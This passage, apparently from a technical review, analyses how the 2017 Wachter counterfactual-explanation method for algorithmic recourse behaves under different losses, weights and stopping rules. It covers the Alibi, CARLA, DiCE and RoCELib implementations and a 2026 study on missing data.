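The bottom of the accepted range matters because a linear search approaches the target from the applicant's side and stops at the first λ that brings the score within tolerance. For the applicant at −1, with a target of 0.5 and λ doubling from 0.1, a tolerance of 0.6 stops the search at λ = 0.8. The score is then −0.08, and the lender refuses the loan. A tolerance of 0.4 requires one more doubling, to λ = 1.6, which gives a score of 0.14, and the lender grants the loan.

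Setting the target on the threshold is common, but it fails the rule for any positive tolerance. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, describe the 2017 method with a target score of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, and a search over weights "until f(x′) = s". Taken literally, that condition sets the tolerance to zero, so on a linear model the loop would run until the shortfall disappeared in the computer's rounding.

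The tolerance must also be in the same units as the target. For a target probability of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 is about 0.2 in score. For a target of 0.9, the same tolerance allows a score nearly 0.5 too low.

### The same search with an L1 distance

The 2017 tests used an L1 distance, and the shortfall then behaves differently. Take one feature with a weight of 1 and a gap of 1. The loss is

(δ − 1)² + μ|δ|.

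For positive δ the slope of the loss is 2(δ − 1) + μ, which is zero at δ = 1 − μ/2, so the shortfall is μ/2. At μ = 0.1 the search ends 0.05 short, and at μ = 1 it covers only half the gap. At μ = 2 or more it returns the input unchanged, because even a small first step adds at least as much to the distance term as it takes off the prediction term. With a squared distance the search always moves at least a little, because the slope of that distance is zero at the start.

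With a feature weight of *w*, the search stops μ/(2|*w*|) short of the target, whether the applicant starts far below it or fairly close. If the applicant starts within that amount of the target, the search changes nothing. So if the target is the threshold and μ is 0.1, someone who scores −0.04 gets their own data back as a counterfactual.

This makes it easier to choose a target past the threshold, because the condition for flipping the decision, *s* ≥ μ/(2|*w*|), doesn't depend on the applicant's starting score. With a weight of 1 and a target of 0.5, any μ up to 1 works for every refused applicant. With the squared distance, μ had to be smaller for applicants with lower scores.

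With several features and the distance scaled by the MAD, only the feature with the largest |*wₖ*| × MAD*ₖ* changes, and that product replaces |*w*| in the formula. A near-constant shortfall might explain why all three diabetes results were 0.51, if the women started at high risk and the network's slope was similar for each. Wachter and colleagues do not report enough to check this.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

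So far the prediction term has used the score, but Wachter and colleagues' diabetes network returns a probability, and squaring the error in a probability creates a new difficulty. The example here uses a logistic model with one feature of weight 1, an L1 distance and μ = 0.1. An applicant whose probability of approval is 0.01 needs to raise the feature by 4.6 units to reach 0.5.

If the target is a probability of 1, the squared error is (1 − *p*)², and one unit of the feature reduces it at a rate of

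2*p*(1 − *p*)².

At *p* = 0.01, the prediction term falls at a rate of about 0.02. The distance term rises five times as fast, at a rate of 0.1, so a search that starts at the applicant's own data stays there. The prediction term falls slowly because its rate includes the factor *p*. A logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so the less likely approval is, the weaker the push towards it.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, does not have this problem. For a single input, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired class, −ln *p*. Its slope here is 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 at the start. The search moves off and settles where the two slopes balance, at 1 − *p* = μ, or a probability of 0.90. For a feature of weight *w*, the balance is at

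*p* = 1 − μ/|*w*|.

This is above 0.5 only if μ < |*w*|/2. With *w* = 1 and μ = 0.6, the search would stop at 0.4 and the lender would refuse the loan.

| Prediction term | Slope at the start | Final probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the probability, target 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | refused |
| Squared error in the score, target 0 | 9.2 | 0.49 | refused |
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.90 | granted |

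The two refusals have different causes. In the second row, the search stops just short of the threshold because the threshold is its target, and a higher target would fix that. In the first row, the target can't be raised because it is already 1, the highest possible probability. With cross-entropy, the search flips the decision by targeting a probability well above the threshold, so it overshoots and raises the feature by 6.8 units when 4.6 would have been enough.

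For the squared error in the probability, the applicant's own data is only a local minimum. The loss is 0.98 there and 0.63 at a probability of 0.74. A search that starts between these two points, at a probability above about 0.056, ends at 0.74 and flips the decision. The random restarts in the 2017 method could therefore find a counterfactual for this applicant. A smaller μ could also flip the decision, but the change is abrupt. At μ = 0.020 a search from the applicant's own data doesn't move, and at μ = 0.019 it ends at a probability of about 0.90. No value of μ would make it stop just past 0.5.

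### An "optimal" weight that falls short

The shortfall formula can also be used to check published work. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the 2017 method with methods for making adversarial examples. One of these, DeepFool, repeatedly moves the input towards the decision boundary. On a linear model with its threshold at 0, it reaches the boundary in one step, −(*f*(*x*)/*W*)*w*.

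For a linear score and a squared Euclidean distance, their first lemma gives the counterfactual change as

δ = *m*(*ww*ᵀ + μ*I*)⁻¹*w*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. (They write μ as λ.) This simplifies to *mw*/(μ + *W*), the same minimum as above. But the 2021 preprint goes on to derive an "optimal" weight, μ = *W*/(*W* − 1), at which the search is supposed to reach the target exactly and match DeepFool. Putting that weight into the lemma leaves a shortfall of

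μ*m*/(μ + *W*) = *m*/*W*.

With *W* = 2 and a gap of 1, the "optimal" weight is 2 and the search covers only half the gap.

The error is in the preprint's appendix, which drops a factor of 1/μ when it inverts the matrix. The change then becomes μ*mw*/(μ + *W*), which grows as the penalty on distance grows. The preprint notes that the optimal weight can be negative, which happens when *W* is below 1. A negative μ would reward distance, and the loss would have no minimum at that optimal weight.

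Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) corrected this in the version published at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference. They removed the "optimal" weight, and the counterfactual now matches DeepFool's result only in the limit as μ goes to zero, which agrees with the shortfall formula.

A confusing sentence in the published version still describes increasing the weight step by step until the score equals the target, as in the 2017 paper. But the weight now multiplies the distance, so increasing it moves the score away from the target. With *W* = 2 and a gap of 1, raising μ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10 raises the shortfall from 0.05 to 0.33 and then to 0.83.

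On a linear model, DeepFool and the exact minimum both change the features in proportion to *w*, so they should rank the features identically. On logistic regressions for the COMPAS and Adult datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues found average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These results suggest that the searches people run differ somewhat from the formula, perhaps because they limit the range of each feature or stop before the minimum.

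### Curved models

Part of this analysis also applies to nonlinear models, which are most of the models that need explaining. In any differentiable model, the gradient of the squared prediction term is zero at an input exactly on target, however large λ is. Moving back towards the original input still reduces the distance term, so the search cannot settle exactly on target with either a squared or an L1 distance. As with the diabetes searches, an exact global minimum cannot lie past the target either. If the target is on the threshold, the exact minimum for a neural network therefore does not flip the decision, just as for a linear model.

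The rate of improvement also carries over, under conditions that Nocedal and Wright set out. If the results converge to an input that meets the target and the model's gradient there is not zero, λ times the shortfall approaches a constant, so once λ is large enough, multiplying it by ten cuts the shortfall to about a tenth.

Gradient descent is sure to find the global minimum on the linear model, but on a curved model it may settle in a local minimum, which can lie on either side of the target. Suppose a credit score rises as people use up to 20 per cent of their card limit and falls when they use more, and the lender approves anyone between 5 and 40 per cent. An applicant uses none of the limit. A search that starts there ends just below 5 per cent, where the lender still refuses. A random restart at 80 per cent moves down towards the applicant and can settle just below 40 per cent, where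 the lender approves. This result is valid, but it is about eight times as far from the applicant as it needs to be, and a program that keeps only the result with the lowest loss might well discard it.

Raising λ may also fail to bring the search to the target. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* shows that when each round finds only an approximate minimum, the results can converge to a point that violates the constraint. At such a point, the gradient of the squared miss is zero. One example is a local maximum of the score that is still below the target.

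The search can also fail in a flat region. Many neural networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The score of such a network is made of linear pieces, and the shortfall formula holds exactly inside each piece, with that piece's weights. If those weights are all zero, *W* = 0 and the shortfall equals the whole gap at every λ. A decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent on a single tree leads back to the original input.

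## Three programs that implement the method differently

The open-source libraries Alibi, CARLA and DiCE differ in how they handle the settings that Wachter and colleagues left open. The numbers in a results table row labelled "Wachter" may come from Alibi, CARLA or another library such as rocelib, whose version has its own defaults.

The logistic example shows how much these choices matter. The model has one feature with a weight of 1, the applicant's probability of approval is 0.01, and the lender approves at 0.5. The feature must rise by 4.6 units for the probability to reach 0.5.

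### Alibi: the largest weight that still passes

Alibi's program minimises

(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + μ Σ*ₖ* | *xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ* |,

where *f* is the probability of the desired class. It does not divide the changes by the median absolute deviation, so the result depends on how the user has scaled the features. By default the target is a probability of 1.0 and the tolerance is 0.05, which means that the program accepts any probability of 0.95 or more. Each search starts from the person's own data and not from random values.

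Seldon warns that the best μ varies between datasets, and even between people in the same dataset, so the program searches for it in two stages. It first lowers μ from 0.1 to as little as 10⁻¹⁰ to find a range in which some results pass the tolerance. It then repeatedly halves that range to find the largest μ at which a result still passes.

The largest passing μ is the right one to look for because raising μ can never move the minimum farther from the original input. Let the exact minima at two weights μ₁ < μ₂ have prediction terms *P*₁ and *P*₂ and distances *d*₁ and *d*₂. Each has the lowest loss at its own weight, so

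*P*₁ + μ₁*d*₁ ≤ *P*₂ + μ₁*d*₂ and *P*₂ + μ₂*d*₂ ≤ *P*₁ + μ₂*d*₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves (μ₂ − μ₁)(*d*₂ − *d*₁) ≤ 0, so *d*₂ ≤ *d*₁. The largest μ that meets the tolerance gives the closest of the acceptable minima. On a curved model this is only a guide, because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum for one μ and not for the next.

For the applicant who starts at a probability of 0.01, the search doesn't move when μ = 0.1. When μ = 0.01, it ends at a probability of 0.93, which the program rejects although the lender would grant the loan. When μ = 0.001, it ends at a probability of 0.98, which the program accepts. Bisection then narrows μ to about 0.0047, where the search ends at a probability of 0.95. The feature has then risen by 7.5 units, 64 per cent more than the lender requires.

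Alibi's defaults therefore favour validity, even if the counterfactual is somewhat farther from the original input. Seldon suggests lowering the target for a looser definition of a counterfactual. With a target of 0.6 and the same tolerance, this applicant would still get the loan after a rise of only about 4.8 units.

Seldon's Alibi records every input that passes the tolerance during the search. It returns the closest one, along with its predicted class, its probabilities and the μ that produced it. The reference page, *alibi.explainers.counterfactual*, shows that a result starts with "None" in place of the counterfactual. If no input passes, the search has nothing to replace it with.

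The documentation has two slips that could mislead a user. Its formula for the objective takes a minimum over *x*′ and a maximum over the weight, as Equation 2 does, but the weight multiplies the distance instead of the prediction term. The maximum is therefore infinite for every input except the original, so the formula can't rank the candidates. The two-stage search is a better description of what the program does. The reference page also describes the starting weight as belonging to the prediction part of the loss. A user who believed this might raise the weight to flip more decisions, but a higher weight keeps the search closer to the original input.

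Changing the settings in Alibi may also have no effect. Seldon warns that the first explainer a user creates in a session fixes the parameters for any later ones, unless the user resets TensorFlow, which Alibi runs on. A researcher comparing tolerances of 0.05 and 0.4 could unknowingly run 0.05 twice.

### A wrapper with a tolerance of 0.51

*WACH* is short code that makes Alibi's program available in CEL, a research library. It keeps Alibi's target of 1.0 and its starting weight and learning rate, both 0.1, but sets the tolerance to 0.51, with the comment "want counterfactuals with p(class)>0.99".

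The tolerance would have to be 0.01 to match the comment. With a tolerance of 0.51, the lowest acceptable probability for the desired class is 1.0 − 0.51 = 0.49. In a two-class model, that leaves 0.51 for the original class, so the decision stays the same. In a three-class model, 0.49 may be enough to change the decision, for instance if the other two classes have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.21.

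A search can easily land in the narrow gap between 0.49 and 0.50. The applicant's probability starts at 0.01 and passes 0.49 before it reaches 0.50, and Alibi returns the closest input that passed the tolerance. If the search takes small steps, the lender will probably refuse that input. In the example, the gap spans 0.04 units of the feature, so a search with steps of 0.02 lands inside it. A search with steps of 0.1 may jump over it, in which case the user gets a valid counterfactual by luck. A tolerance of 0.49 would have kept Alibi from returning a refused input and raised the distance by less than 2 per cent.

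A separate check on the predicted class would make the 0.51 harmless in this respect. The wrapper's target is any class "other" than the original, which Seldon describes as finding an input with a different predicted class. But Seldon gives only the tolerance as a condition for accepting a result. The wrapper's online documentation still included the 0.51 and its comment in April 2026.

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) present the library in *CEL* as a benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets. They built it partly because researchers test these methods under different conditions, which can make a difference in set-up look like a difference between methods. The 14 include "Wachter", but their main classification comparison shows seven other methods, so the 0.51 cannot have affected it.

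The method does appear, as "WACH", in their comparison on regression, where the model predicts a number. They set the target at the original prediction plus 20 per cent of the outcome's range, and measure validity by the average distance from that target. A regression model has no class probabilities, so a target probability of 1.0 with a tolerance of 0.51 has no obvious meaning here, and someone must have adapted either the settings or the code.

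The wrapper's documentation expands WACH as "Weighted Actionable Counterfactual Explanations" and describes a method that weights features by how easily people can change them. But the code doesn't pass any such weights to Alibi, and Alibi's program has no setting for them.

### CARLA: a weight that can turn negative

CARLA is a library for comparing methods on the same data and models. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) used it to compare 11 methods on three datasets. Their version of the method, called "Wachter", uses cross-entropy instead of squared error and measures distance with L1. The learning rate and starting μ are both 0.01. They count a counterfactual as successful if its probability is above the decision threshold, for example 0.5, and set no tolerance around a target.

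A μ of 0.01 hardly restrains the search. For the applicant in the example, this loss is lowest at a probability of 0.99, which takes a rise of 9.2 units. If the program stops as soon as the decision flips, the applicant needs a rise of only 4.6. The stopping rule therefore affects how close the counterfactual is to the applicant far more than the weight does. Pawelczyk and colleagues, however, do not list a stopping rule among their settings for the method.

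According to a user's report on CARLA's GitHub page, during a long search the code subtracts 0.05 from the weight μ every "n_iter" iterations, where n_iter is a setting. From its default of 0.01, μ would fall to −0.04 and then to −0.09. The user asked whether this reading was correct, since a negative weight would encourage the search to move away from the person's data. In November 2025 the report still had no reply from the maintainers and no fix.

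Lowering μ after a failed search is sensible, and Alibi does it too. But Alibi lowers μ through powers of ten, so it always stays above zero, whereas subtracting a fixed 0.05 from 0.01 makes it negative immediately.

With μ at −0.04, the loss for the applicant is −ln *p* − 0.04*d*. Raising the feature lowers both terms, so the loss has no minimum, and the search continues until the program stops it or the feature reaches a limit. The negative weight does not prevent the decision from flipping here, because it pushes the feature the same way as the prediction term. But it makes the counterfactual farther from the applicant, particularly when the model has several features. If the model has a second feature with a weight of only 0.001, the search at μ = 0.01 leaves it unchanged, because changing it would add more to the distance term than it would take off the prediction term. At −0.04, any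 change to the second feature lowers the distance term, and once it has moved slightly in either direction, the search pushes it farther.

A negative weight can eventually harm validity too. After 21 subtractions μ is −1.04, which gives the distance term a steeper slope than the prediction term ever has in this example. A feature that had moved in the wrong direction would then keep moving that way, because the reward for distance would outweigh the loss of probability. This could happen sooner on a neural network, where the useful direction can change as the feature moves.

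Only searches that last for n_iter iterations reach the first subtraction. The running times that Pawelczyk and colleagues published give some idea of which searches these were:

| Dataset | Model | Share of decisions flipped | Average seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Adult | neural network | 0.50 | 15.72 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.02 |
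| COMPAS | neural network | 0.66 | 10.90 |
| Give Me Some Credit | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Give Me Some Credit | neural network | 1.00 | 0.02 |

If the successful searches on the neural networks were as fast as those on logistic regression, the failed searches must have averaged about 31 seconds on Adult and 32 on COMPAS. Such similar averages on different datasets suggest that the program stopped each failed search at a time limit of about half a minute. A search that took 0.03 seconds may well have finished before the first subtraction, while one that ran for half a minute had time for many. If the code already contained the subtraction in 2021, it would mostly have affected searches that failed anyway, and would have distorted the distances reported for the successful ones only slightly.

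This also makes it unlikely that the distance term caused the failures, since a μ at or below zero would have stopped it from restraining the search. Counterfactuals did exist, because a method called Growing Spheres, which samples inputs at random in a widening region around the person, flipped every decision on the same datasets and types of model. One possible cause is that the search started in a flat region. The networks' last hidden layer has only three neurons, and the score is constant wherever all three output zero. A search that starts there never moves, though the 2017 method would try again from random values. Whatever the cause, the figure of 0.50 for Adult describes one implementation with one group of settings, and another program called "Wachter" might do much better on the same network.

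Pawelczyk and colleagues also tuned the competing methods more. They report a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings, for four of those methods, including DiCE. For "Wachter" they list only the values they chose, and their starting μ of 0.01 is the default in the user's report.

In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) also used CARLA's default parameters when they ran "Wachter" as one of several baselines for their own method. A reader can therefore find the starting weight in the code, but can't tell from this how many searches ran long enough for the weight to turn negative, so it's hard to know whether the defect affected the comparison.

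### DiCE: a related method with a one-sided check

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) looks for several different counterfactuals at once. Its loss has a prediction term and a distance term, like the 2017 loss. It also includes a reward for variety and a penalty that keeps categorical features consistent. The reward for variety is zero when there is only one counterfactual.

The source code that InterpretML publishes for DiCE uses a hinge loss as the default prediction term. For an applicant who wants approval, this is

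max(0, 1 − *z*),

where *z* is the score behind the probability, with 0 corresponding to 0.5. The hinge loss falls at a constant rate until the score reaches 1, a probability of 0.73, and is zero from there on. Unlike a squared error, it doesn't flatten out as the search nears its target, and a score above the target adds nothing to the loss.

The distance is an L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation, as in the 2017 tests, but averaged over the features. The proximity weight, DiCE's name for μ, stays at 0.5 throughout. If the feature in the example has a median absolute deviation of 1, each unit of change reduces the hinge loss by 1 and adds 0.5 to the weighted distance. The search therefore continues until the probability reaches 0.73, which raises the feature by 5.6 units. If the model's weight on that feature were 0.4 instead of 1, each unit would reduce the hinge loss by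 only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it adds to the weighted distance, so a search starting from the applicant's own data would not move.

DiCE runs for at least 500 iterations and at most 5,000. It stops before the maximum only if the loss is barely changing and every counterfactual has a probability on the desired side of the stopping threshold, 0.5 by default. It makes this check after rounding the features to realistic values, which matters because rounding can undo a narrow flip. It has no upper limit on the probability, so it would not reject a counterfactual whose probability of getting the loan is far above the threshold.

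During the search, DiCE also saves the valid set of counterfactuals closest to the threshold, and returns it if the final set is invalid. If it never found a valid set, it still returns the final candidates, along with their predicted probabilities. A user who ignores those probabilities could mistake a failed search for a successful one.

If the desired class is 1 and the user sets the stopping threshold below 0.5, the code replaces it with 0.75. A user who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 to make the search easier therefore gets a stricter one.

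### Settings to report

Two programs that search equally well can get different benchmark results if they handle failures differently. Suppose each finds a valid counterfactual for 60 of 100 refused applicants. If the first program returns nothing for the other 40, its validity is 100 per cent when researchers count only the counterfactuals it returned. If the second returns its last attempt for those 40, its validity is 60 per cent. Their average distances aren't comparable either, because the first program's average leaves out the applicants who were hardest to help. Furman and colleagues report both validity and coverage, the share of people for whom a method returns anything.

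The table gives the default settings and the result for the example applicant, ignoring any limits on the range of the feature.

| | Alibi | WACH wrapper | CARLA | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction term | squared error in the probability | squared error in the probability | cross-entropy | hinge loss on the score |
| Starting μ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Change in μ | swept down, then bisected | swept down, then bisected | minus 0.05 every n_iter iterations, by the user's account | none |
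| Target | probability of 1.0 | probability of 1.0 | the desired class | score of 1 or more (probability of 0.73) |
| Accepts | 0.95 or more | 0.49 or more | above the decision threshold | 0.5 or more |
| If nothing passes | no counterfactual | no counterfactual from Alibi | counts as a failure | the last candidates |
| Rise for the applicant | 7.5 | as little as 4.55, and refused | 4.6 if it stops at the threshold, up to 9.2 if not | 5.6 |

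For other researchers to reproduce a "Wachter" baseline, a paper must report:

- the program and its exact version, with any changes to the code;
- the prediction term, and whether it uses the score or the probability;
- the distance, and how the authors scaled the features;
- the starting weight, which term it multiplies, and when and by how much it changes;
- the target, the decision threshold, and the tolerance or stopping margin, all in the same units;
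- the optimiser, the learning rate, the starting point, the number of restarts, and any limit on iterations or time;
- how the program chooses among several acceptable results, and what it returns if there are none;
- whether the authors checked the decision again after rounding, and whether their averages include the failed searches.

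## A 2026 test of the weight, the stopping margin and the learning rate

In April 2026, Leofante and colleagues tested how the stopping margin, the learning rate and the weight between closeness and validity affect the 2017 method. The test is the last part of a study of missing data, and its results are hard to understand without the rest of that study.

They compared ten methods on four tabular datasets, which cover wine quality, diabetes, the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025), in *RobustX*, had introduced the Python library that supplied most of the methods. The datasets have between 4 and 11 numerical features, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each dataset, Leofante and colleagues trained a two-layer neural network to sort inputs into two classes, then drew 100 test inputs at random. They deleted one, two or three values from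 every input and filled the gaps with one of three estimates:

- the feature's average in the training data;
- an average over the most similar training examples (k-nearest neighbours, or KNN);
- a prediction from the other features (multiple imputation by chained equations, or MICE).

Nine of the ten methods received only the completed input. The tenth, ARMIN, was designed for missing values, so it received the input with its gaps, estimated the missing values several times with MICE and looked for a counterfactual that was valid across those estimates. The target for every method was the class opposite to the one the network gives the true input.

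Leofante and colleagues use the power plant as their main example of why anyone would want an explanation when an input is missing. The model uses temperature, atmospheric pressure, humidity and steam pressure to predict whether the plant will meet its output target. If the humidity sensor fails, an operator may still want to know what change would raise the output. They think a loan is a poorer example, because a lender's model gives no decision on an incomplete application, so there is nothing to explain.

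### Why valid counterfactuals can give failed recourse

Their illustration has two features and a model that gives the desired class when the two add up to at least 4. The true input is (1, 1), but the first value is missing and the estimate for it is 2. The search therefore starts from (2, 1) and finds (2, 2), which is valid. The advice is to raise the second feature by 1. Doing this to the true input gives (1, 2), which adds up to 3, so the decision stays the same.

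The estimate was too high by 1, and the counterfactual lay exactly on the threshold. If the search had continued to (2, 3), the advice would have been to raise the second feature by 2, and (1, 3) would have been just enough.

The same reasoning works for any linear score. Let *x* be the true input, *x̂* the completed one, *x*′ the counterfactual and δ = *x*′ − *x̂* the advised change. Then

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*′) − (*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)).

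The bracket is the amount by which the estimate overstates the score. The advice works if the counterfactual lies at least that far past the threshold. Overshooting the threshold means extra effort for the person when the data are complete, but when some values are estimates it also makes the advice more likely to work.

### The results with missing values

Nine of the ten methods gave a valid counterfactual every time. The exception was the 2017 method, with a validity of 84.6% ± 14.3%. Leofante and colleagues do not state the settings they used for it in this comparison. Recourse validity was lower for every method, and lowest on the power-plant data. With two values missing there, the results for the 2017 method and for MCE, an exact method that returns the closest valid counterfactual, were:

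| Estimate | Validity, 2017 method | Recourse validity, 2017 method | Validity, MCE | Recourse validity, MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| MICE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The formula above explains most of the last column. Since MCE looks for the closest valid input, its counterfactuals lie barely past the threshold. (RoCELib, a library closely related to RobustX, documents a default margin of 0.0001 for its exact solver.) The advice therefore works when the estimate is below the true score and fails when it is above. If the errors go either way equally often, about half the advice should work, which is roughly what MCE achieves with KNN and MICE. Filling in averages is worse because it pulls an input towards the middle of the data, usually towards the other class.

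On the concrete data, all the 2017 method's counterfactuals were valid. Its search was less exact than MCE's, but its advice worked more often, with recourse validity at 0.78 against 0.53 using MICE and 0.62 against 0.44 using averages. With averages, its counterfactuals were also farther away, at a mean L1 distance of 0.69 against 0.44.

Five of the ten methods are "robust", meaning that they were designed to produce counterfactuals that stay valid if the model changes slightly. Leofante and colleagues expected these methods to handle missing values better too, and the results confirmed this. With one value missing, their median recourse validity was 0.856, against 0.713 for the other five. With three missing, the figures were 0.703 and 0.589. All the robust methods also moved inputs farther than MCE did.

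### What happened when the settings changed

Leofante and colleagues ran the 2017 method on 100 test inputs for each combination of settings and plotted the recourse validity. Their weight runs from 0, where only validity counts, to 1, where only cost counts.

On the concrete data, recourse validity stayed high even at a weight of 0.98. On both the concrete and the power-plant data, lowering the weight below 0.8 made no further difference, so the plots of weight against learning rate start at 0.8. A higher learning rate and a larger stopping margin tended to improve validity by about the same amount. Once the margin was 0.5 or more, a lower weight improved validity again. But validity on the power-plant data remained at about 80 per cent even at a weight of 0, when distance had no effect on the search.

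In the 2017 paper, raising the weight on the prediction term brings the search to its target. In the 2026 test, the weight mattered only near one end of its range or when the stopping margin was very large. The program's stopping rule can explain this.

### An explanation from the code

The explanation below is an inference from RoCELib's source code. RoCELib and RobustX are evidently versions of one library. Their descriptions match almost word for word, and their documentation describes the same program for the 2017 method, apart from a few changed names. Leofante and colleagues do not say which version of RobustX they ran, so the explanation applies to their results only if their version worked the same way.

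RoCELib's program starts from the completed input and uses ADAM to minimise cross-entropy plus the L1 distance multiplied by a weight called "lamb". By default, lamb is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the stopping margin is 0.001. The search ends when the probability passes 0.5 by the margin, or after half a minute. Unlike the 2017 method, the program never changes lamb during a search or restarts from random values.

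The distance term is weaker than lamb suggests. The code adds the cross-entropy to the distance for each feature separately and then sums the results, so it counts the cross-entropy once per feature. The distance weight is therefore

μ = lamb / (number of features).

For the four features of the power-plant data, the default lamb of 0.1 gives a μ of 0.025.

To see how the settings interact, take a logistic model with four features, each with a weight of 5, and an input with a score of −1. The desired class begins at a score of 0. Following the code step by step gives these results:

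| Stopping margin | Learning rate | lamb | Final score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.95 |

In the first two rows, a tenfold increase in lamb barely changes the result. The search stops shortly after the decision flips, long before it reaches the minimum of the loss. Until then the weight can affect only the path, and here the cross-entropy is so much steeper than the distance term that the path hardly changes. The weight would noticeably change the result only if it were strong enough to keep the search from reaching the threshold.

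The learning rate matters more because the search moves in steps. As long as the gradient keeps the same direction, ADAM changes each feature by roughly the learning rate at every step, however steep the loss is. In the example, each step raises the score by about 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, the first step raises it by 2, from −1 to 1.

The program then takes another step before it stops. In each round it computes the probability, moves the input, and then compares that probability with the margin. It therefore checks the probability for the input before the move but returns the input after the move. At a learning rate of 0.1, the score has already reached 1 when the second round begins, and the program returns an input with a score of 2.8.

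Leofante and colleagues suggest that larger steps help because they carry the counterfactual farther across the boundary before the search stops. The code supports this, and the late check adds to the effect. By the recourse formula, the advice in the first row of the table fails if the estimate overstates the score by more than 0.38, while the limit for the third row is 2.8. A larger stopping margin helps in the same way. With a margin of 0.2, the search can't stop until the probability reaches 0.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.85.

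*Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a method that generates counterfactuals during training and trains the model on them. With a threshold of 0.5, the learning rate of the search had no discernible effect on the share of counterfactuals that reached the threshold. This seems to conflict with the result from Leofante and colleagues, who measured recourse validity. The two results are compatible if a higher learning rate mainly makes successful searches end farther past the threshold, which would raise recourse validity without making more searches succeed.

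### Why the weight matters again at a margin of 0.5

A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't pass 0.5 by more than 0.5. At a margin of exactly 0.5, a search raising the probability can stop only when the computer rounds it to exactly 1, which takes a score of about 17 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. A search lowering the probability would need it to fall below 0, which is impossible. The stopping rule therefore almost never applies, and the search continues until the time limit. By then it has usually settled near the minimum of the loss.

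The weight decides the result there. With cross-entropy and an L1 distance, a linear model's minimum lies at a probability of 1 − μ/|*w*|, as long as that is past the starting point. In the example this is 0.95 when lamb is 1 and 0.995 when it is 0.1. Both counterfactuals are valid, but the one found with lamb at 0.1 stays valid if the score is overstated by up to 5.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the other. A lower weight can therefore raise recourse validity even if it flips no more decisions for the completed inputs. When lamb is 0 there is no minimum, and the search keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

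This makes the advice more reliable, but reaching a score of 5.3 takes more than six times as much change as reaching 0.

### Two scales for the weight

The weight in the study may not be the lamb parameter in RoCELib's code. Leofante and colleagues describe a scale on which a weight of 1 means that only cost counts, whereas a lamb of 1 in RoCELib does not reduce the cross-entropy term at all. On the power-plant data, raising lamb from 0.8 to 1 would raise μ only from 0.2 to 0.25. The study may instead have multiplied the distance by its weight λ and the prediction term by 1 − λ. If the prediction term also counted only once, μ would be 4 at a weight of 0.8, 49 at 0.98 and infinite at 1.

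Each possibility fits one of the findings better. If the weight is lamb, the distance term was still weak at 0.98, which would explain why validity on the concrete data stayed high there. But it is then hard to see why values above 0.8 should matter when lower ones don't. The 0-to-1 version explains that, since nearly all of the increase in μ happens at the top of the scale, but it makes the high validity at 0.98 more surprising.

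On the 0-to-1 version, the late check could also undo a flip. In the same example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 0.98, the distance term has no slope at the start, so the first step follows only the prediction term and takes the score from −1 to 1. The distance term then outweighs the prediction term, and the second step brings the score back to about −0.4. The program checks the probability for the score of 1 and accepts it, but returns the input with a score of −0.4. A smaller learning rate would not solve this, because the distance term would pull the score back before it reached the threshold.

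Someone who wants to repeat the test would therefore need the loss written out, not just the value of λ.

### Whether local minima explain the 80 per cent

Leofante and colleagues attribute the low validity on the power-plant data to local minima. That, or something like it, must be part of the explanation, because MCE found a valid counterfactual for every one of the 35 inputs on which the 2017 method failed, out of 100 inputs with two missing values filled in by KNN estimates.

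Failed searches can't account for all of the missing 20 per cent in the settings test, however, because the plots show recourse validity. MCE always flips the decision for the completed input, but its recourse validity on the power-plant data was only 0.23 to 0.51 with two values missing, so errors in estimating those values are enough to cause failures. Leofante and colleagues do not state how many values were missing in the settings test or how they estimated them, so we can't work out how much of the 20 per cent these errors explain.

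A long search with a weight of 0 should overcome many of these errors by going far past the threshold. But before RoCELib's program starts searching, it checks whether the completed input is already in the desired class, and if so it returns that input unchanged, whatever the settings. In the two-feature example, an estimate of 3.5 for the missing value would give (3.5, 1), which adds up to 4.5 and is already in the desired class. The program would count this as a valid counterfactual and recommend no change, leaving the true input, (1, 1), in the undesired class.

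If a fifth of the completed power-plant inputs had already crossed the threshold in this way, recourse validity could not exceed 80 per cent at any weight, margin or learning rate. This would also help to explain why, oddly, the 2017 method's validity on the power-plant data in the earlier results was highest (0.93) with the crudest estimate, the average, and lowest (0.65) with KNN. Averages probably pushed more inputs over the threshold before the search began, so more of them counted as valid without a search. They may also have left the remaining inputs closer to the threshold and so easier to flip. Recourse validity, however, was lower with averages (0.28) than with KNN (0.45).

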